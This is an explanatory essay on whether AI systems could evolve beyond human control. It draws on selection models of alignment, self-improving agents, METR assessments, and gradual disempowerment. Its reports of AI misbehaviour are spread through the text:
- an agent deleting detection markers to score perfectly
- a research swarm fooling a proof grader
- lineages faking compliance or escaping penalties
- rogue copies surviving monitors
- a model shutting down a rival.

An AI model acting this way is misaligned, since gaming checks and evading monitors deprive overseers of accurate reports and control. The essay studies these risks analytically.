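f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(hA/hH)/r

If the formula gives a value below 0, f* is 0, and if it gives a value above 1, f* is 1. The formula holds only when *s* is above one half, because if people restore instances at random, selection favours no alignment. The term p/c is the value of alignment as insurance. The next term subtracts the help that people mistakenly give to self-directed instances, and the last subtracts the lineage's ability to recover without people.

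Suppose failures occur in 2 per cent of generations, helping costs 5 per cent of an instance's resources, and people restore 90 per cent of aligned instances and 10 per cent of the others. Then p = 0.02, c = 0.05, s = 0.9 and r = 0.8. If the lineage cannot restore itself at all,

f* = 0.4 − 0.98 × 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.4 − 0.1225 ≈ 0.28

So selection favours a lineage in which a little over a quarter of the instances help people. With some ability to recover alone,

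f* = 0.2775 − 1.225 × (hA/hH)

which reaches zero when hA/hH is about 0.23. The lineage stops helping people long before it can recover as well without them as with them.

The calculation assumes that instances of the same lineage choose independently. This is the assumption I would least like to rely on, because such similar systems may all make the same choice.

 Copies of one model tend to behave alike in the same situation. Lo and Zhao work out the extreme case, in which all instances of a lineage act together in each generation. The lineage can then no longer spread its risk, and selection favours either full alignment or none. With the same numbers and no self-restoration, the advantage of full alignment is

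0.02 × ln(0.9 / 0.1) + 0.98 × ln 0.95 ≈ 0.044 − 0.050 = −0.006

This is negative, so the aligned share drops from 28 per cent to zero.

Ordinary payment could favour alignment much more strongly than rescue after failures does. If people also reward instances in normal times, with the same 90 per cent accuracy, full alignment is advantageous once r × B is at least *c*, where *B* is the reward as a fraction of an instance's normal yield. Here the required reward is 0.05 / 0.8, or 6.25 per cent of normal yield. The case without rewards is therefore pessimistic, at least while customers can tell which systems help them.

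### How the incentive could disappear

A lineage can reduce its need for people by investing in its own recovery. In the example, each unit of resources spent on helping people adds r × hH / c = 16 × hH of restoration. If a unit spent on self-repair adds more, selection favors self-repair instead and the aligned share falls straight to zero.

The same can happen without any new technology. If people can restore only a fixed total amount, each instance's share shrinks as AI systems multiply. A lineage that starts with hA/hH at 0.05 passes the threshold of 0.23 once the AI population reaches about four and a half times its starting size. Whether the population can stay that large depends on whether it can keep growing without human help.

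People might also stop distinguishing between helpful and unhelpful AI. Checking what a system has done takes effort, but everyone benefits from the alignment it encourages, so each person does better by leaving the work to others. Suppose careful people achieve 90 per cent accuracy and careless people restore instances at random. In the example, selection favours some alignment only if overall accuracy exceeds about 77.5 per cent, which requires more than 69 per cent of people to be careful. Below that level, careful people put effort into checking and gain nothing from it, so their numbers fall further. Even above it, their numbers grow only if they keep enough of the benefit for themselves to outweigh the effort.

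Lo and Zhao treat carefulness as a heritable trait that spreads because careful people have more descendants. This is hard to take literally, because companies and governments would make most of these decisions, and a government can tax everyone to pay for inspectors. The free-rider problem is still real, and it could operate much faster through budgets than through reproduction.

### Why some alignment may not be enough

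An aligned share that suits AI lineages need not be large enough for people. Lo and Zhao write human population growth as

growth = g + L × [f × b − (1 − f) × d]

where *g* is growth without AI, *b* is the benefit from aligned activity, *d* is the harm from self-directed activity, and *L* is the influence of AI, which rises as AI systems become more numerous relative to people. If *L* can rise without limit and AI can outgrow humanity without its help, people survive in the long run only if *f* exceeds d / (b + d). When benefit and harm are equally strong, that is one half, so the 28 per cent in the example would not save them. If the benefit is three times as strong as the harm, 25 per cent is enough, but only while hA/hH stays below about 0.02.

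An AI population that cannot restore itself is less dangerous in this model, even if it is poorly aligned. As people decline, they restore fewer AI systems, so each failure does more damage to the AI population, and people recover. If the AI population can restore itself, the outcome can depend on chance. In one set of 1,000 simulations with identical starting conditions, alignment rose far enough to secure human growth within ten human generations in 52 per cent of cases. More early failures helped, because they held back the AI population while people built up their capacity to restore it.

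Much of the pessimism comes from an assumption that self-directed AI harms human population growth. A system that ignored people might not harm it, although it could still compete with them for resources. Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 combinations of assumed values, with no rewards and no self-restoration, and the aligned share exceeded the required share in only 2.4 per cent of them. When they added a reward of 20 per cent, this rose to 36.4 per cent. They say these figures are not probabilities, because nobody knows the realistic ranges for the assumed values.

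### Penalties that reward appearances

At present people can simply refuse to copy systems that misbehave. Lo and Zhao model this as a penalty that removes a fraction of the offspring of any instance that evaluators judge to be self-directed. A lineage can accept the penalty, comply, pay to look compliant, or pay to copy itself outside human control. In their example, evaluators are wrong 10 per cent of the time, complying costs 10 per cent of an instance's yield, faking costs 15 per cent and escaping costs 20 per cent. Relative growth is then:

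| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Faking | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Systems still gain from misbehaving if the penalty is light. If it is harsh, faking compliance becomes the better choice, because evaluators sometimes punish compliant systems by mistake. Compliance prevails only when the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent.

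More accurate evaluation widens the range of penalties that favour compliance. If evaluators were wrong only 5 per cent of the time, any penalty above about 11 per cent, however harsh, would favour compliance. But if faking took less effort than complying, no penalty would. In the model, the effort needed to fake compliance is fixed, although more capable systems might well find it easier.

Alignment that depends on penalties can also erode when the penalties end. If people then restored instances at random, a fully aligned lineage with a 5 per cent disadvantage per AI generation would shrink, relative to a self-directed one, to about 8 per cent of its starting size over 50 AI generations (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08), which Lo and Zhao count as one human generation. The decline can be much slower if people still favour helpful systems. In three such simulated cases, the average aligned share was at least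 87 per cent over the first human generation, and it typically took 12 to 45 human generations to approach its long-run level. Technology would surely have changed the numbers by then, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the long-run values.

### How fast different kinds of evolution work

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare three ways in which a population could adjust to a sudden change. The environment used to reward a certain action 40 per cent of the time and now rewards it 60 per cent of the time. As in the example of the task and the rule, a lineage does best by matching that frequency. One individual in 10,000 already belongs to a lineage that does so, and the rest are still at 40 per cent. The growth that a lineage loses by choosing the action with frequency *f* when the right frequency is *q* is

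loss = q × ln(q / f) + (1 − q) × ln[(1 − q) / (1 − f)]

which is about 0.081 per generation for f = 0.4 and q = 0.6. Near the right value, the loss shrinks roughly with the square of the gap, so closing nine-tenths of the gap removes about 99 per cent of the loss.

Under Darwinian evolution, behaviour is fixed and the adapted lineage has to take over. It must grow from one in 10,000 to about 90 per cent of the population, which takes roughly

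(ln 10,000 + ln 9) / 0.081 ≈ 141 generations

The average in Lo and Zhao's simulations was 145. If the adapted lineage started at one in a million, it would need about 57 more.

Under Lamarckian evolution, the unadapted lineage also learns and passes on what it has learned. If it closes 10 per cent of the remaining gap in each generation, it has closed nine-tenths after

ln 0.1 / ln 0.9 ≈ 22 generations

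and it does not matter how rare the adapted lineage was. Slow learning loses this advantage. At 1 per cent per generation, adaptation takes 223 generations, longer than under natural selection alone.

In what Lo and Zhao call agent-directed evolution, the system also tries out variants of itself before it learns, and an evaluator picks the best. Each variant closes a random fraction of the gap, up to one half. Because of this limit, increasing the number of variants per generation from one to ten shortens adaptation only from 6.2 generations to 3.9.

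The speed is harmful if the evaluator has the wrong target. If it steers the system towards 50 per cent instead of 60, the system gets there quickly and its scores keep improving, but it goes on losing about 0.020 in growth per generation, a quarter of the original loss. More variants only bring it to the wrong target sooner. An error can also go uncorrected for longer when the target is nearly right than when it is badly wrong. Natural selection can still correct the population through the few individuals that were right from the start, but their advantage is so small that they need roughly 450 generations to draw level, compared with about 114 if the others had never changed.

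These figures count generations, and each generation may take longer when a system has to test many variants one after another. The model also keeps the ability to learn and search constant, so it does not include an intelligence explosion. Its most generous assumption is that every variant moves towards the target and differs only in how far it gets. Harris does not assume this, so fitness can fall in his model. How fast self-designing AI would adapt depends on how often its proposed changes are improvements, which experiments with self-modifying systems could measure.

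## AI systems that build their successors today

Programs that design their own successors already exist outside mathematical models. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes the best-documented example, a system of AI agents that rewrite their own code. An agent is a language model that can use tools and work through a task in many steps. The large AI companies do something similar on a far bigger scale, with people and models working together to produce each new model. How close either comes to evolution outside human control depends on who copies the systems, who changes them, what gets passed on and who decides which versions continue.

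### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine takes part of its name from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea of a Gödel machine, which would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues replaced them with tests. Their system begins with one coding agent, which has a tool for running commands and another for editing files. The program around the agent's language model evolves, including its tools and the order in which it works, but the model itself stays the same.

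In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. The parent analyzes the logs of its test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive even if it scores worse than its parent. Otherwise the system discards it.

A high score makes an agent more likely to become a parent, and having offspring makes it less likely. In simplified form:

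weight = score / (1 + number of working offspring)

An agent that solves 50 per cent of the tasks and has four offspring gets a weight of 0.5 / 5 = 0.10. An agent that solves 20 per cent and has no offspring gets 0.20, so it is twice as likely to reproduce. This lets low-scoring lines continue, which is useful for the same reason a harmful mutation was useful in the evolution of EQU. The lineage of the best agent in one run included two versions that scored worse than their parents.

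After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in open-source software, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it had risen from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves finer editing tools and had started making several attempts at a task and choosing the best.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed. When the original agent made all the changes, progress soon tapered off, which suggests that the evolved agents had become better at improving agents. Without the archive, one bad change made later improvements harder. The gains carried over to a newer model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the original agent solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent. The gains carried over less evenly between tests. The agent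 that evolved on SWE-bench doubled the original agent's score on Polyglot, but the one that evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20 to 24.5 per cent.

People set the tests. Other researchers had written both benchmarks, and Zhang and colleagues decided which one counted and how the system chose parents. The agents could not alter those rules. They ran in sealed environments with time limits, and a single run took about two weeks and cost a considerable amount in model access. This is clearly breeding in Boudry's sense, but it has the usual weakness of breeding by test, which is that an agent can score well without doing what the test was meant to measure. In a side experiment meant to reduce false claims of having used a tool, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect such claims.

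Later systems automate more of the process. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions two, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by all of its descendants, much as Harris's lineage exponent does. People still choose the tasks these systems have to do well on.

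### Copying without permission

An AI model is a file, and a company may run thousands of copies at once. But those copies exist because somebody asked for them and pays for the hardware. For AI systems to evolve outside human control, they would have to be copied without anyone's approval.

AI systems have copied themselves in tests, including the two experiments that Müller and colleagues cited against Boudry. It is harder for a copy to last once people start looking for it. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed the risk of "rogue deployments", meaning agents that run without permission, inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the summary in URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), agents at the time could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them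 very robust.

Monitoring systems caught more than 80 per cent of misbehaviour in artificial scenarios. But a rogue copy that evades a monitor once has probably found a blind spot that will still be there the next day. The survivors would then be the copies that the monitor cannot detect, as in Ofria's experiment. More of them would survive than if each day brought an independent 80 per cent chance of detection, in which case only 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000, would last five days. The assessment is also nine months old, and the models have improved a good deal since.

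### How much of the research AI does

AI now produces much of the variation at the AI companies. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding product, said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). The work also includes deciding which experiments are worth running. In this wider role, Claude is said to "lead" 26 per cent of AI development tasks, a figure included in Nathan Calvin's list of criticisms of Anthropic, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

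METR has made the most careful attempt to measure what all this does to the pace of progress. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewing staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

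METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the extra speed. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, but none of them explains why it has lasted. The part due to AI would then be

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7 times the old rate

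Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure for their own work. In informal polls, those using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers this very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because people answered with little effort and because one person's gain is not the company's. The two figures can both be roughly right, though. If AI made 45 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go

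1 / (0.55 + 0.45 / 12) ≈ 1.7 times as fast

Even if AI did that 45 per cent instantly, the result would rise only to about 1.8. The pace therefore depends mostly on how much of the remaining work AI can take over. METR found that research at Anthropic still advances mainly through people using AI as an assistant, though there are some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more.

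There are several reasons for caution about the estimate. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that the index covers well-specified tasks that software can grade, so progress on messier work may have been slower. The years used for comparison may also have been unusually slow. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a road map.

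The estimate matters for Anthropic's own rules, which set a threshold at the point where AI helps the company make two years of progress in one. Anthropic plans to tighten security and monitoring before reaching it, and said in August that its models had not done so. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. When Anthropic decided in November that a newer model had not crossed it either, Mowshowitz objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR's figures ruled out such confidence.

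Nobody has published a comparable measurement for the other companies, so the only evidence is what they say about themselves. The blogger therandomarchivist, in *2027*, quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill". The following month, OpenAI rated its GPT-6.2 Astra model "High" for self-improvement. Such statements show where the companies think they are heading, but also help sell shares and subscriptions.

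### A forecast for 2027

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its predictions sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. They mean, roughly, AI that a company would give up all its human researchers to keep, even if those researchers were the best in the world. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

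METR's report was their main reason. They derive from it the same AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times, which even the most aggressive version of their own model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of happening by November 2026. They then made the forecast in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
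| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending employees' reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Keeping only the runs of their full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement is limited evidence because every row relies on data from a single company, and two rely on the same METR estimate of 1.7, so an error in that estimate would affect both. The full model had also just failed to predict the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues tried to find out why but reached no strong conclusion. They say they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt these would change the overall result.

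The AI Futures Project's changing forecasts are another reason for caution. The group became known for "AI 2027", a scenario it published in April 2025. At the end of that year it moved its date for superintelligence to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns*. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved one member's date for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, reported little further change. The group deserves credit for revising in both directions, but forecasts that move by years within months are not very precise.

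The neuroscientist Gary Marcus called the original scenario "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", and the AI safety researcher Fazl Barez disagreed with its dates. Both spoke before METR's findings, so their objections do not address the new evidence. Mowshowitz made the opposite criticism of the forecasters in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, arguing that people surprised by the report had ignored what the companies were already saying.

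If the forecast is right, AI will soon produce nearly all the variations in its own design. Change would then be much faster and harder for people to follow, but this alone would not determine who chooses which designs continue.

### Habits that pass between agents

AI produces a growing share of the designs, data and code used to build each new model. People can at least inspect these inputs, but agents also pick up habits from one another while they work, without anyone training them to.

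Cheating can spread quickly through shared records. *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026), summarised by the technology site tbreak, describes agents that were proving mathematical statements and storing what they learned in a shared library. They had honestly proved 37 statements when one agent found a way to fool the automatic grader. The swarm then used this trick to get the remaining 34 past the grader in 27 minutes. About 24 per cent of the agents audited the false proofs, warned others or filed complaints, but they had no way to stop the cheats.

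The strength of the effect outside experiments is less clear. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that found one another's exploits on a message board. They probably found it only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have encouraged a tendency they already had.

None of this requires a model to copy itself or change. The habit passes through what the agents read, so clearing their records should remove it. It becomes lastingly heritable if it stays in a library that later agents use, or if developers train the next model on records that contain it.

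### Whether people can see what they select

People still do most of the selecting, but companies now select models directly for their ability to build successors, because a model that helps to produce the next one is worth keeping for that reason alone.

They also want models that behave well, but it is uncertain how reliably they can recognise such models. Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to be severely misaligned throughout their behaviour without anyone noticing. It nevertheless raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low", as the Japanese technology site @IT reported in *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*. In one controlled test where several agents shared a workspace and competed for resources, the company's Mythos 5 model shut down a rival.

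In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that monitoring at Anthropic was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

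This was a fairly light review, based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no redactions. Its conclusion is reassuring about July but much less so about the future, because it depends on AI capabilities, the factor that is changing fastest. If capabilities are growing at twice the old rate, the main reason for calling the risk low will stop holding sooner. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

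If a company can test an AI system's speed well but its honesty only poorly, it will select strongly for speed and only weakly for honesty, even if it would prefer otherwise. This is still breeding rather than natural selection, but poor measurement makes the outcome Hendrycks worries about more likely.

### What still depends on people

AI already does much of the work of variation and inheritance, but sustained copying and selection happen only with human help. There is no public evidence of AI systems that copy themselves, compete and persist without anyone's support. Such a population would need chips, electricity, money, and either permission to run or a way to run without it.

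Chips are probably the firmest of these limits. A hidden copy might run on a few rented or stolen computers, but training a more capable successor takes far more. Calvin's list of criticisms also includes Anthropic's deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, and nobody could easily obtain that much unnoticed. The chips also need factories, data centres and power stations, all of which people run. The AI Futures Project's model of December 2025 allowed for power shortages, late data centres and limited chip production, as Isshiki explained in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*

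These needs may not slow progress much in the near future. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind about this several times and was not confident. Even if chips never run short, their owners can refuse to supply them. That limit would disappear only if AI could build and power its own hardware, or reliably get people to do so.

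Customers and investors fund AI development. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 for which he had data. Companies use this revenue to buy more computing power, which they use to build better models. An escaped AI system would have to earn or steal the money to grow, whereas companies pay for the growth of a system that stays and sells well. So for now, pleasing customers leads to far more copies of a model than escaping could.

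In principle, permission is the easiest support to withdraw, because a company can stop its own agents whenever it likes. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed the idea, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it. METR, which was inside Anthropic at the time measuring how much faster the company had become, estimated that a company in Anthropic's position would progress about 40 per cent more slowly if it stopped using AI in its research, while any rival that had not agreed to do the same would not slow down.

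## Gradual disempowerment: losing control without a takeover

A company can stop its own AI agents only while it can operate without them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose that option even if no AI system resists or seeks power. Firms, governments and individuals would each replace people with AI because it worked better, until people had little influence left over the economy, culture or the state. Joy described the same slow drift, and *Gradual Disempowerment* examines how it could happen in one institution after another.

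### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues observe that large institutions mostly give people what they want, although nothing guarantees this. People influence institutions deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also do so without trying, because institutions cannot run without people. A factory needs workers who are well enough to turn up, and an army needs soldiers who will obey. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this unintended influence matters more than the deliberate kind, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

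States that depended entirely on human labour have still seized property and committed genocide. That dependence only limited such abuses, because a system that failed to meet its people's basic needs eventually collapsed.

Disempowerment can be relative, where people stay comfortable while their share of wealth and influence shrinks, or absolute, where they struggle to get food, land and energy in an economy that looks rich. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that the loss is permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain their influence.

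### Work and spending

In most markets today, people both do the work and buy the products. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and pay has long made up about 60 per cent by the measure Kulveit and colleagues use. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply coffee because they are paid to, and their customers can usually afford it because they are paid for work too. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to do the rest. If AI takes over the rest, most money will no longer reach consumers as wages, and firms will have less reason to make what those consumers want.

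CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* (2026) gives the example of a hammer manufacturer who has known the workers' families for years and does not want to lay anyone off. Then a competitor buys robots and AI agents, and customers keep buying the cheapest hammer. The owner can automate or close, and the workers lose their jobs either way.

Other pressures also push employers toward automation. Employers pay social security contributions and follow safety rules for people but have few such obligations for AI. Once a job looks likely to disappear, fewer people train for it, which leaves employers more dependent on automation.

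The job losses might not be gradual. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms that combine people and machines, has two outcomes. In one, every firm slowly reduces its share of human workers. In the other, firms are either all human or all machine, and the human ones can vanish suddenly once AI production becomes cheaper. Suppose people can make a hammer for $10, while the cost of making one with machines starts at $16 and falls by 10 per cent a year:

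after four years: 16 × 0.9⁴ ≈ $10.50

after five years: 16 × 0.9⁵ ≈ $9.45

All the human firms are still in business in the fourth year, but in the fifth none of them can match the price. An observer could have predicted this from the cost of machine production, but not from employment figures.

### Ideas that no longer need human hosts

Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas, habits and beliefs as variants that compete to spread. Some, such as recipes and money, spread because they help the people who adopt them. Others exploit people, but a belief that destroyed its community usually disappeared with that community. Ray's parasites in Tierra faced the same limit. If AI systems write, recommend and discuss most of what circulates, an ideology could keep spreading while it ruined the people who held it.

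An early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models, including Llama 3.1. A pattern of behaviour can therefore pass from model to model through public text. In this case people were still in control, since they did most of the spreading and AI companies now usually adjust their products to suppress the behaviour.

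Human culture could flourish and still lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this outcome with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures are marginal in the states around them.

### What happens to a government when wages shrink

States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Some invented figures show how the first of these ties could weaken. A country produces 100 units a year. Workers receive 60 and pay 30 per cent of it in tax, and owners of capital receive 40 and pay 20 per cent:

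revenue = 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 18 + 8 = 26

Workers supply 69 per cent of the revenue. AI then triples output, while wages fall to a tenth of the total:

revenue = 0.3 × 30 + 0.2 × 270 = 9 + 54 = 63

The government now has more than twice as much money, and workers supply only 14 per cent of it. If bad schools or an epidemic cut wages by a tenth, government revenue would fall by 1.4 per cent, compared with 7 per cent before. If the owners moved a tenth of their capital abroad, revenue would fall by almost 9 per cent, compared with 3 per cent before. Even a finance minister who wanted only the best for citizens would have a growing reason to prioritise data centres over schools.

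The government could use the extra money to pay everyone a generous income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would only move the problem, because citizens would then depend on the state for their living just when it no longer relied on them.

Their precedent is the "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes. Kulveit told CBS News that oil states tend to be authoritarian because they do not rely on taxes from most of their citizens. Norway is an exception, as it was already a democracy when it found oil and remains one. But Norwegians still work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so Norway is only a partial test of the scenario.

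AI could weaken the other ties too. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order, officials can apply a harsh rule leniently, and rulers have to fear revolt. Automated weapons and administration would remove the first two checks, and better surveillance would weaken the third. Elections could continue, and people without jobs could still vote. Pensioners have considerable political influence in many democracies although they do little paid work, but these states still need workers, who expect to become pensioners themselves.

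### How one failure spreads

Kulveit and colleagues point out that companies can influence governments, and governments can influence public opinion, through the same channels that might restrain them. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to shape both policy and public attitudes. In the example above, the owners of AI-run capital provide 54 of the government's 63 units of revenue, so the government would probably listen when they opposed limits on automation. Looser limits would raise their profits and give them more to spend on campaigning against the remaining limits.

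Culture could add to this, because people who love an AI companion may support rights for AI systems, including the right to own property. In an online discussion also titled *Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic listed assumptions under which people would stay in charge. One of the paper's co-authors replied that the one about AI rights would probably be the most important and the first to fail, but could also imagine serious disempowerment without any of the assumptions failing completely.

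### Selection among firms and institutions

Paul Christiano had already described a catastrophe without a coup in *What failure looks like* (2019). In his first story, machine learning makes society much better at pursuing whatever is easy to measure. Police forces, for example, would reduce reported crime instead of actual crime. People would correct such measures for a while, until the system became too complicated for them to follow. In his second story, some AI systems seek influence and behave well because that is the best way to get it, until many of them fail or defect at the same time. The argument made by Kulveit and colleagues requires only something like the first story.

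In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) imagines a "production web" of automated companies that trade with one another faster than any human-run firm can. They sell people cheap goods for years, then gradually stop serving them and use up the land, water and air that people need. Critch tells three versions of the story, changing whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first and whether banks keep up, and all three end the same way. He argues that competition pushes everyone in the same direction, so correcting one AI system or closing one company changes little. Because he wrote all three versions himself, their shared ending illustrates his argument but is not evidence for it.

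Unlike a takeover, gradual disempowerment does not require any AI system to seek power. Nor does it require AI systems to evolve to be selfish, as Hendrycks argues they will. They could stay obedient and, with people approving every copy, count as domesticated by Boudry and Friederich's test. Selection acts instead on ways of running a firm, an army or a community. A practice that needs fewer people spreads when the firms using it grow or when rivals copy it. This resembles biological selection only loosely, since a firm can change its methods without dying and a government can change which methods are profitable. It can also be much faster, because a board can adopt a rival's practice within months.

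People could start to lose influence before AI replaces any of them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, predicts that people working alone will first have to compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams win business even when their work reflects values that their human members do not hold, a growing share of important work will reflect those values.

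### Could owners and voters still give the orders?

Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, wrote a useful reply in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he presents as rough notes. He accepts that most people could lose their influence but doubts that everyone would. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do, competition may push their wages down to subsistence level, as in Hanson's models, or governments can tax those wages. People with money would still decide which films, news and companions AI systems produce. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control.

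Davidson concludes that gradual disempowerment would mostly lead either to a small elite with extreme power or to problems caused by AI that does not do what people intend. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either outcome. He also thinks handing decisions to aligned AI could be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and that it might increase people's real control over events.

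This is a strong objection to the claim that *humanity* would lose control, but it offers little reassurance to anyone outside the elite. If a thousand people keep their power, the other eight billion have still lost theirs in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe. The objection matters more for deciding what to do, because a thousand powerful people could still change course and might have to be persuaded or stopped.

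AI advisers could help people understand their situation more than they could relieve competitive pressure. The hammer manufacturer understood the situation and still had to automate. Davidson answers that only a few states and companies would have to agree, that they deal with one another repeatedly, and that AI could help them negotiate. Repeated dealings make cooperation stable if the others can punish cheating later, but they don't help if cheating once gives a country a permanent lead.

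Davidson also makes the strongest case he can against his own view. With about twenty leading AI companies and hundreds of firms adapting their products, people might come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks. Those who insisted on honest AI would use less AI and start fewer companies, so their share of wealth would shrink. Davidson found this argument more convincing than he had expected. But it depends on AI being somewhat misaligned without seeking power, and he doubts this would last once millions of AI systems were working on alignment.

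### Does owning capital protect people?

The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work, and finds that labour's share of income tends towards zero. Workers need not become poorer. If wages stay at 60 units while output grows from 100 to 6,000, labour's share falls from 60 per cent to 1 per cent, but workers can buy as much as before. However, people who live on wages would own almost none of the new economy.

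*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) explains why this could make inequality grow without limit. Until now, a rich family that kept buying hammers eventually ran short of workers to use them, so each extra hammer was worth less and labor became more valuable. If machines can use the hammers, this no longer happens. Since the rich save more and often get better returns, their share would keep growing. In a reply, *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Albrecht (2026) points out that the argument involves many separate questions, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who actually pays a tax.

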